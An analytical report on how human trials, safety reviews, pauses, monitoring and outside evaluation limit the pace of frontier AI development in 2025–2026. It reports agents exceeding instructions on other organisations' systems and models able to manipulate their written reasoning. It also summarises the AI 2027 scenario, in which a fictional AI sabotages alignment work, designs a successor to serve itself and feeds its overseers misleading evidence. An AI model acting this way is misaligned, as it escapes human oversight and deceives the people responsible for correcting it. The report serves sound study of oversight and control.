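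The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, as did five of the 76 without it. The success rates below come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial. The ratios come from Hong and colleagues.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
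| Handling liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. But the interval for the core tasks is so wide that AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that one or two lucky participants could change the result. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, reliably detecting a doubling of the internet group's rate would take about 330 people per group.

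There were signs of a modest benefit. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. For 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group completed the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model.

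Lack of practical skill may explain fewer of the beginners' failures than the trial first suggested. In the DNA task, 56 members of the AI group requested the right pieces but only 12 finished, a success rate of 21%. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reread the participants' notebooks and found that many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could work, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41%. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so the others might not have done as well. Choosing the pieces is a computer task, and the 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a new trial could find a larger benefit.

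### Nine models before publication

The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The sessions account for only eight weeks of that.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 26 June 2025 | Design, pilot tests, ethics and biosafety approval, recruitment, training |
| 26 June 2025 | First session |
| 7 August 2025 | Participants in the AI group get GPT-5 |
| 18 August 2025 | They get Claude Opus 4.1, with five sessions left |
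| 22 August 2025 | Last session |
| 18 February 2026 | Hong and colleagues publish the results |
| 6 November 2026 | Rodriguez and colleagues publish their reanalysis |

Publication came almost eight months after the first session. If the team's year ended then, preparation must have taken at least four months.

Righetti counted four frontier models that companies launched during the trial. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists five more that were out by the time the results appeared: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. That makes at least nine new models, and participants had used only two of them, both near the end of the trial.

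### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

METR ran a quicker trial with software developers, collecting data from February to June 2025 and publishing the results in July as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

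The tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

The slowdown is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, because the models were much weaker and the developers knew their own code unusually well. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed may be more lasting. They thought their tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI, but the tasks took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the Anthropic staff who reported working 12 times as fast made the same error, they were really working eight times as fast. That would still be a huge gain, but nobody has measured how well people judge their own speed when agents work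 alone for hours.

### Developers who refused to work without it

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust its results. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

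Some developers wouldn't join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR (2026) reports that between 30% and 50% of participants kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

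Withholding the tasks where AI helps most can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. With AI, eight of them take 5% less time and the other two take 90% less. AI saves 22% of the time overall, but if the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5%.

Timesheets had also become less reliable, because developers worked on other things while an agent was running. METR now thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than in its raw results, but it can't say by how much.

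Researchers can avoid the problem by giving every participant AI and varying the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. People have less reason to refuse under this design, and because METR chooses the task, participants can't keep the best tasks out of the study. But the pilot used a single task, and it measured the newer model's advantage over the older one rather than over working without AI.

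Researchers can also study people who have already adopted AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare how work changed as firms adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but total output rose by less. With agents, code reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to revisions more often. Nobody had to give up AI for this study, but firms that adopt early may differ from the rest in ways the comparison can't fully account for. The study is some of the best evidence that human review already limits the gains from coding agents, at least in ordinary software firms.

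### Which parts of a trial AI can shorten

The biology trial gives a rough idea of where the time goes and how much of it AI could save.

| Part of the trial | What AI could do faster | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics approval | Draft the application and look for gaps | The committee's own judgement |
| Recruitment | Write adverts, screen applicants, arrange schedules | Finding people who are free for eight weeks |
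| The task itself | Very little | All 39 sessions |
| Follow-up | Predict later results from early ones | Waiting to see whether the predictions were right |
| Analysis | Read transcripts, write code, draft the paper | Independent checks and permission to publish |

A trial may need further ethics approval after it starts. On the second day of their trial, Hong and colleagues relaxed the standard for moving on from the warm-up because so few people had passed it, and the ethics board had to approve their changes to the plan. An AI could prepare a request for such changes in minutes, but the board would still have to decide whether they were acceptable.

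Hiring more staff or recruiting more participants would not have shortened the sessions in the biology trial, because cells need days to grow and the researchers wanted to see what beginners could learn over eight weeks. A two-week trial would have answered a different question, and even fewer people would have finished. The trial had no follow-up after the last session, so it can't show whether people kept their new skills, and testing them six months later would have made it six months longer.

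Analysis has the most room for improvement. The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts per person per day, or roughly 65,000 in total. People need months to check these conversations for bad advice, while an AI could read them in hours. The AI would need to be better than the models in the trial, though, or it might miss the mistakes they made.

Suppose preparation takes four months, the sessions two and the analysis six. If AI halves the preparation and cuts the analysis to a week, the trial takes a little over four months instead of a year. Even if everything except the sessions became instant, the trial would still take two months. Righetti says companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release.

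Righetti therefore suggests running trials about every six months and testing several models together, which adds little cost once the participants have been recruited. A model released on a random day would wait three months on average for the next trial to start, and another two for the sessions to finish. Righetti also mentions a continuous trial, which would keep recruiting people and give them new models as the models were released. That would remove most of the three-month wait, but the sessions would still take two months.

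### What companies use instead

The quickest substitute for a trial with human participants is to test the model alone. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks that test how well agents interpret raw laboratory data. A company can run such a test on every new model without recruiting participants. But tests of the model alone can fail to predict how much it will help people. o3 scored high on virology questions, yet the models gave beginners little help in the laboratory.

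Computer-based tests can include human participants, but they still leave out the physical work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that beginners with AI did much better than beginners with only the internet, and also outperformed experts. The longest tasks took up to 13 hours, so such a study can finish far sooner than an eight-week trial. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' research abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

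Companies can also ask experts, who may answer within days. Before the biology results came out, specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They misjudged how hard the tasks were and overestimated how much AI would help. The experts in METR's first trial also expected too much from AI. Overestimating AI is safer than underestimating it when a company is deciding whether to guard against a weapon, but more dangerous when it is deciding whether an agent can work without supervision.

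A trial can improve later judgements even when its results come too late for a particular release. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk converged after forecasters saw the trial's results and each other's predictions. Agreement doesn't make the forecasts right, especially for newer models. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on inexperience to prevent biological misuse, because the simplest forms need only basic laboratory skills.

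The cautious option is to add safeguards before anyone has shown that they are needed. Righetti recommends this partly because filters for dangerous biology questions can take teams of engineers months to build. If a company waited for a worrying result before starting, it would have to delay the release or leave people exposed to the risk in the meantime. But an early filter will block some legitimate scientists' questions, perhaps for a risk that turns out to be small. The company can adjust a filter on a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

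### Late results rather than late models

So far, trials like these have not delayed AI research. Companies released at least nine models without waiting for the biology results, and developers can train a model's successor without knowing how much the current one helps a beginner. METR took eleven weeks to estimate Anthropic's acceleration, using internal data instead of a trial.

The greater danger is applying an old result to new models. A policymaker who read in February 2026 that AI had not significantly helped beginners was reading about models from the previous summer. A manager who relied in early 2026 on METR's finding of a 19% slowdown would probably have been wrong even about the direction of the effect.

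Some of a trial's findings stay useful for longer. The internet group's results give future researchers a baseline for what beginners can do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. Active Site wants to repeat its trial as models improve. It has also advertised a *Summer Humanities Fellow* position, in which people with little biology experience would teach themselves laboratory techniques for another study.

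A trial would become a human gate if a regulator or a company's own rules required its results before a release. At the biology trial's pace, each model's release would wait almost eight months from the trial's first session. That would delay customers' access more than research, because the company could keep using the model internally to build the next one. If the rule covered internal use too, and building each new model took two months, even a trial with instant preparation and analysis would add another two months per model, halving the pace of development.

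## Safety review and pauses at OpenAI, from GPT-4 to GPT-6

OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. Two years later, some testers had only days to evaluate its newest models, according to the Financial Times. In 2026 the company slowed down again and twice stopped training its most capable models.

A safety review just before release mainly delays customers' access to a model, while a review before staff may use the model delays research. The disputes over GPT-4o and the 2025 models were about release, but the 2026 pauses delayed research.

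### From six months to a few days

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had about a week to test GPT-4o before its launch that May. OpenAI says in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries tested the model at successive stages of its training over several months. Both accounts can be right, since the last round of tests could still have taken a week.

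Months of testing early versions of a model are less useful if the model changes late. If a company tests a model for 90 days but changes it 10 days before release, its testers have had only 10 days with the released version.

OpenAI replied to the Financial Times report of April 2025 that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests. Automation speeds up the search for problems that somebody has already thought of, because a program can put ten thousand questions to a model overnight. It helps less with problems nobody has anticipated, and someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

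More testers can make up for some of the lost time. Suppose a tester finds a particular fault on average once every 300 hours of use. Ten testers working 40 hours each would have about a one-in-four chance of missing it in a week, while a hundred testers would almost certainly find it. So part of GPT-4's six months went to accumulating hours of testing, which more people, or agents acting as testers, could now supply in days.

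The rest of the review time is latency, because testers may need weeks to learn how a model behaves before they know what to look for, and some faults appear only after long use. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) expects more capable models to have more of these problems, such as those involving many agents, long tasks or memory. If so, a thorough review will take longer even as models become faster to build.

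### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses followed several incidents in which its agents exceeded their instructions on computer systems belonging to other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face and US government agencies.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Shut down the service in which models run code during training, then restored it with restrictions |
| July and August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
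| 7 August | Moved work on Astra to more secure environments |
| 18 August | Announced the two-week pause and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold |
| 1 September | Rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 18 November | Published a policy of reviewing models before staff use and again before release |

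On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that gave models a closed-off space to run code. Much of the company's reinforcement learning depended on that service, so the computing power used for this training fell sharply. Staff then reviewed each type of work separately to decide whether it could safely restart.

The restrictions of 7 August applied to one family of models. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might be able to find and exploit new security flaws without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its testing and stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level, which made it the first to trigger the framework's requirement for safeguards during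 development.

The review was still fairly quick. OpenAI reached a firm rating 25 days after the first warning and began releasing the model within days of that. Customers therefore waited about a month after the warning for a model that OpenAI considered more dangerous than any before it. The total wait may have been longer, because OpenAI had been strengthening its safeguards since July.

The September pause covered evaluation as well as training. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to 25 September, but OpenAI later said the pause started on the 20th. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

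The two pauses add up to about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October. Some projects were delayed for longer, because the largest reinforcement learning run and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold after the first pause ended.

### What the time went on

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes "great cost and delays to frontier research" to substantial engineering work. Staff had to isolate the programs that run model-written code, cut riskier work off from the internet, remove shared services that an agent might attack, and test the result. Safety and alignment projects moved to the new environments first. Little of the delay seems to have come from waiting for human approval.

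Agents could do much of this engineering. OpenAI expects models to carry out most security work soon, including defence against other models. Future pauses for similar repairs could then be much shorter. Somebody would still have to decide whether the repairs were good enough, and a model's assurance about its own containment is weak evidence for that decision.

OpenAI also changed what people do while a model trains. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Training needs no human approval until there is an alert, but a person must clear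 any serious alert for training to continue.

False alarms could turn this human check into a major delay. If a training run produces one alarm a day that staff can't rule out within half an hour, and each takes six hours to investigate, the run loses a quarter of its time. Better detectors would reduce the delay more than faster staff would. Stopping the model is no longer slow. By November, a central system could halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

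OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. With a fixed number of chips, those models can do only 1/1.2 as much work, a loss of about 17%. Over a year that equals two months, while a two-week pause takes up 4% of a year. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the loss from monitoring, because running models is only part of the computing in a training run. OpenAI also says the overhead varies a lot. Automated monitoring spares people from reading millions of transcripts, but it adds to the demand for chips, which may already be the tighter limit.

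### What OpenAI did with the spare chips

In the week after 7 August, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply that OpenAI had given Astra about a quarter of the chips before the restrictions. If Astra's share was *a*, the rise elsewhere was 0.172(1 − *a*). This equalled 85% of the fall in Astra's share, or 0.85 × 0.592*a*, which gives *a* ≈ 0.25.

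| For every 100 chips in use before | Before 7 August | The following week |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

Total use fell by only about 2%. How much research slowed depends on how useful the work on other models was. If an hour on another model contributed as much to OpenAI's future models as an hour on Astra, the company lost about 2% of its progress that week. If it contributed half as much, the loss was about 14%. If only work on Astra counted, the loss was 59%.

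The true loss was probably towards the lower end. Researchers try most ideas on small models before large ones, so work on other models was still quite useful. Before 7 August, most of the chips used for Astra-class experiments were running tests of the new safety and security measures. The fall in Astra's use was therefore partly a fall in safety testing, and the July shutdown had already reduced that use before the fall began.

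The effects of a one-week restriction are a poor guide to those of a longer one, though. Researchers can spend a week on smaller experiments without losing much, but after three months they would have a long list of promising ideas and no large model to try them on. Teams also use up their best substitute projects first, so a team that moves its chips to its second-best project in week one may be down to its tenth-best by week eight.

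The July shutdown had a different effect because many projects shared the service that ran the code. With it down, researchers couldn't simply switch to another model, and total reinforcement learning computing dropped. A pause on a whole kind of training is therefore likely to slow a company more than a pause on a single model. OpenAI's figures don't cover pre-training or the chips that serve customers, so some of the idle chips in July may have been moved to those uses.

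The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* fairly describes the August data as a measurement of what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work. OpenAI imposed the restriction to keep a potentially dangerous model out of insecure environments, not to slow the whole company. The restriction could serve that purpose even if OpenAI used every spare chip for other work. Slowing AI progress in general would require a different rule.

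### A wait before staff can use a model

The policy that OpenAI published in November requires one review before a model passes from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for safety documentation during training too. It describes full "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments used in other safety-critical industries, as an aspiration, because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. Without an agreed standard of proof, reviewers may take longer to decide, or may decide quickly on little evidence.

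Some proposals set a minimum wait instead. annawang suggests that a company should wait ten days after registering a new version of a powerful model with an auditor before using it internally for anything except safety testing. The company would register the model by filing a hash, a short code computed from its weights, so that it couldn't swap in another version later. The wait might rise to 90 days. An auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, such as an attack by a harmful model that only the new one could stop.

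The cost depends on what the company may do while it waits. Suppose that building the next model takes 60 days with the new model's help and 90 days with the old one's. If the wait blocks only internal use, the old agents carry on with the research. In *X* days they finish *X*/90 of it, and the new model then does the rest at its own speed, so the total is

*X* + 60 × (1 − *X*/90) = 60 + *X*/3 days

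A wait that also stops all work on the successor adds the full *X* days.

| Length of wait | Only release waits | Internal use waits | Work on the successor waits too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 60 days | 63 days | 70 days |
| 14 days | 60 days | 65 days | 74 days |
| 90 days | 60 days | 90 days | 150 days |

At these speeds, a two-week wait before internal use lengthens the cycle by only 8%. The relative delay grows with the new model's speed advantage. If the new model could build its successor in 9 days, compared with 90 for the old model, the same wait would lengthen the cycle from 9 days to almost 22. The wait could therefore become the step that limits the pace if AI research accelerates the way some people expect. Supporters of the wait would also want it most under those conditions.

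annawang prefers to let training continue during the wait. If testing a version stopped all further training, companies would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. Better methods would also pile up unused, and the company might make a sudden jump when the wait ended.

Anthropic has begun to try something similar. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company will experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses frontier models to train later ones. It has also delayed the public release of its latest model by six weeks, limited employees' use of it in the meantime, and may extend the delay in January. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) calls the decision a training delay, while CyberScoop calls it a delayed release. The limit on employees'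 use is the part that could slow research.

This goes further than Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Citing the model's hacking ability, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software. General customers waited about two months, until 9 June, for a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The system card for Mythos Preview already discussed how much AI sped up Anthropic's own engineering, so the restriction didn't keep the model out of research. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google also restricted customers' access in September, when it withheld its most powerful model from the public.

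Withholding a model from the public while researchers use it can even speed up research, because chips that would have served customers are free for experiments. It also gives the company an advantage over competitors that have to work with weaker models. However, outsiders then know the least about the most capable systems.

### Outside evaluators and the European Union

An outside evaluator who first sees a model a few days before release has to rush the evaluation or delay the launch. Companies have begun to avoid this by letting some evaluators work inside the company. According to CyberScoop, METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture have "employee-like access" at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) compares METR's six embedded staff to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions.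 Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators who are present throughout can study a model while it trains, so most of their work adds no time to the schedule. But they cannot stop a training run, and their influence depends on whether the company's leaders listen and on what the public can read. Redactions removed most of the most informative evidence from METR's report on Anthropic's acceleration. Delays also matter, because a late report, like a late trial, may describe a model that the company has already replaced.

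Regulators can add a check that the company doesn't control. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers a company's internal testing. If they are right, the Commission can keep a model from European customers but can't delay the research that produces the next one. Its planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which Reuters reported on 4 December, may help settle this question.

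### Losing ground or buying time

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, and that its own pause hurt it competitively. If a competitor were three months behind and kept working, 25 days of pauses would use up more than a quarter of OpenAI's lead. That is an upper estimate, because much of OpenAI's research continued. Governments make the same argument about other countries. Asked about AI dangers in September, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it was ahead of China.

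There is also a safety argument against delay. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defensive systems. If attackers will soon have powerful AI anyway, defenders need AI that is at least as good.

Yet Pachocki also wants the industry to slow down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him as saying that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards, and he wants outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce the companies' safety frameworks. He wants a slowdown partly because developers often check a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models can manipulate that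 text or solve multi-step problems without writing any. He therefore expects AI progress to be "increasingly" limited by confidence in monitoring.

Kahn calls Pachocki's reasoning about smarter models circular because Pachocki offers more powerful AI as the answer to the dangers of powerful AI. Their positions are easier to reconcile if defenders get a new model first. OpenAI did something similar in August when it moved safety projects into the secure environments ahead of others, and annawang's proposal would allow safety testing throughout the wait.

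Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that investing in safety is no longer enough, and that companies have to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. According to *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026), Anthropic was still saying in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. By the end of November, it had delayed one of its own models.

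The value of a pause depends on what is holding up safety work. If the work is writing code and running experiments, agents can speed it up as they do other research, and a company could get the same benefit as a pause by giving safety researchers more chips. A pause is more useful for work that needs calendar time, such as an eight-week trial with human participants or the testing that took two months to find some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities. Its value also depends on what people do during it. In late July, most of the chips running Astra-class experiments were used to test safety improvements. In August, most of the chips taken off Astra were moved to other models, and probably only some of that work was about safety.

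Even people who want a slowdown disagree about how much time is needed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research, then a serious attempt at an international agreement. If negotiations failed, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland sees a six-week delay as useful mainly as a signal and a precedent, whereas Amodei thinks a series of such delays might be enough if the law applied them to every American developer.

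Shared rules would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of safety reviews and pauses, at least among the companies they cover. OpenAI now proposes that developers show their safeguards are adequate each time their systems exceed an agreed limit, starting with a check on how well people can monitor the model. It also says it wants Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements based on models' capabilities. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the principles that Amodei wants in American law include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

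Amodei has suggested two ways a government could impose a slower pace. It could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or block the training and deployment of new models until companies have matching safeguards. He is more enthusiastic about the second, because a company can end its own pause by making its model safer. But OpenAI's data from August suggest that if the rule covers one model, a company can avoid much of the slowdown by moving its chips to others and continuing most of its research. A limit on research computing would be harder to avoid, but it would slow careful and careless companies alike, and safety researchers would have to compete for the remaining chips.

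## AI 2027: human approval in a month-by-month scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research over a year. The scenario goes month by month and gives a research speed at each stage, so readers can check where human approval is still required and how long it takes.

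In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, says that vague forecasts are more likely to come true, but detailed ones give people a specific hypothesis to examine. The authors think the events of 2027 could happen up to about five times faster or slower than in the story. The scenario is therefore weak evidence about dates, but it shows what people who expect very fast progress assume about the human steps.

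### From managing agents to watching them

The speed-ups in the story apply to software. At a speed-up of 3, OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as people alone would in three, including the time that experiments take to run. The speed-ups exclude gains from bigger training runs, which had supplied about half of all progress, so overall progress speeds up by only about half as much.

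| Date | Software speed-up | What the AI does | What people do | Who decides what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Writes code for well-specified tasks | Split work into small pieces and supervise it | OpenBrain releases Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | 3 | Almost matches the best research engineers | Each manage a team of agents | OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house |
| March 2027 | 4 | Does all the coding | Choose experiments and manage agents | OpenBrain keeps Agent-3 in-house too |
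| June 2027 | 10 | Does most of the research | Give high-level feedback and try to keep up | OpenBrain releases a smaller Agent-3 in July |
| September 2027 | 50 | Outperforms every human researcher | Barely follow the work | Company leaders hesitate to shelve Agent-4 |
| October 2027 | Above 50 | Runs much of the company | Argue about whether to trust it | A joint committee votes on Agent-4 |

OpenBrain keeps its engineers after March because agents still lack "research taste", the judgement about which experiments to run. Research taste is harder to train than coding because results take longer to arrive and there is less data.

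By April, people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one. If they need three, a month of checking covers ten days of work and leaves twenty unchecked. OpenBrain avoids this backlog by having Agent-2 do much of the checking. This keeps the research from slowing down, but Agent-2 is less capable than Agent-3.

In June of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, researchers work in shifts around the clock and wake up to another week's worth of progress. When they suggest an idea, the agents often reply that they tested it three weeks ago and it didn't work. The web edition estimates that research would slow by 50% if the people left, so people still double the pace, from 5 to 10. This estimate covers how much people help, but the scenario gives no figure for how long the agents wait for them.

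By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are running at roughly 50 times human thinking speed. Together they do roughly as much work as 15 million researchers, but they speed up software progress only 50-fold because OpenBrain has too few chips for their experiments. AI 2027 therefore treats computing power as the limiting step.

Few outsiders can delay any of this. OpenBrain had agreed to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deploying them, but the agreement covers only external deployment, so the models OpenBrain uses for research are exempt. Outside evaluators get the smaller version of Agent-3 a week before its public release. Their first results suggest that, with some retraining, it could help amateurs design a biological weapon. OpenBrain still releases the model, whose safeguards are hard to get around while it runs on the company's own computers.

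### The committee's six-to-four vote

In September, researchers find that Agent-4 does better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been sabotaging the work. Tools that inspect its internal activity also detect activity related to deception and AI takeover at odd times. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 until they understand these results.

A whistleblower leaks the team's memo in October. The government then sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which has to decide whether OpenBrain can keep using Agent-4 for research. The story splits into two endings at this decision. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members changing their votes would be enough to switch the outcome.

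The members who want to continue point out that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company, is only two months behind. To slow down without losing the lead, the United States would have to sabotage DeepCent, probably with military strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty. OpenBrain's chief executive offers a compromise of extra safety training and better monitoring, with research at "almost-full-speed". Public anger, congressional subpoenas, and some officials' fear of both the AI and the company that controls it weigh against continuing.

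In the race ending, OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little and the warning signs disappear, but the problem remains. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and OpenBrain approves Agent-5 for internal use in November after some debate. Agent-5 then makes sure the committee sees only reassuring evidence. By mid-2028 it still needs permission for high-level decisions, but people almost always grant it, and in 2030 AI kills nearly everyone. The committee could have shut the system down until about the end of 2027.

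In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. It brings in several dozen outside experts, making its alignment team about five times as large. The team questions isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past research, and their answers contradict each other. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds a more transparent model, Safer-1, which speeds up research 20-fold instead of 70-fold.

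The committee decides quickly, so most of the delay from stopping comes from using a weaker model. The total delay is only four months. The company reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every intellectual task, in December 2027 in the race ending and in April 2028 in the slowdown. It makes up some of the lost time with chips that the government takes from competitors, which raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

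People soon lose track of the research again. AI systems write most of the safety tests for Safer-4, the superintelligent model, and some alignment researchers beg for more time. OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind. This time the AI turns out to be aligned with its developers, though nobody at the company could have confirmed this. The happy ending is poor evidence that a four-month delay would be enough, because Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it to show how people might stay in control.

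### What the speed-up figures count

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains the choice of speed-ups. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human research ability to far beyond it. For each stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people alone would need to reach the next one, then simulate how much AI would shorten that time.

| Stage | Software speed-up | Time to next stage, people alone | Time to next stage, with AI |
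|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

These medians have very wide ranges. For the last step, the simulated time runs from a few days to more than a century. Kokotajlo and Lifland also give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder can already do the whole research job.

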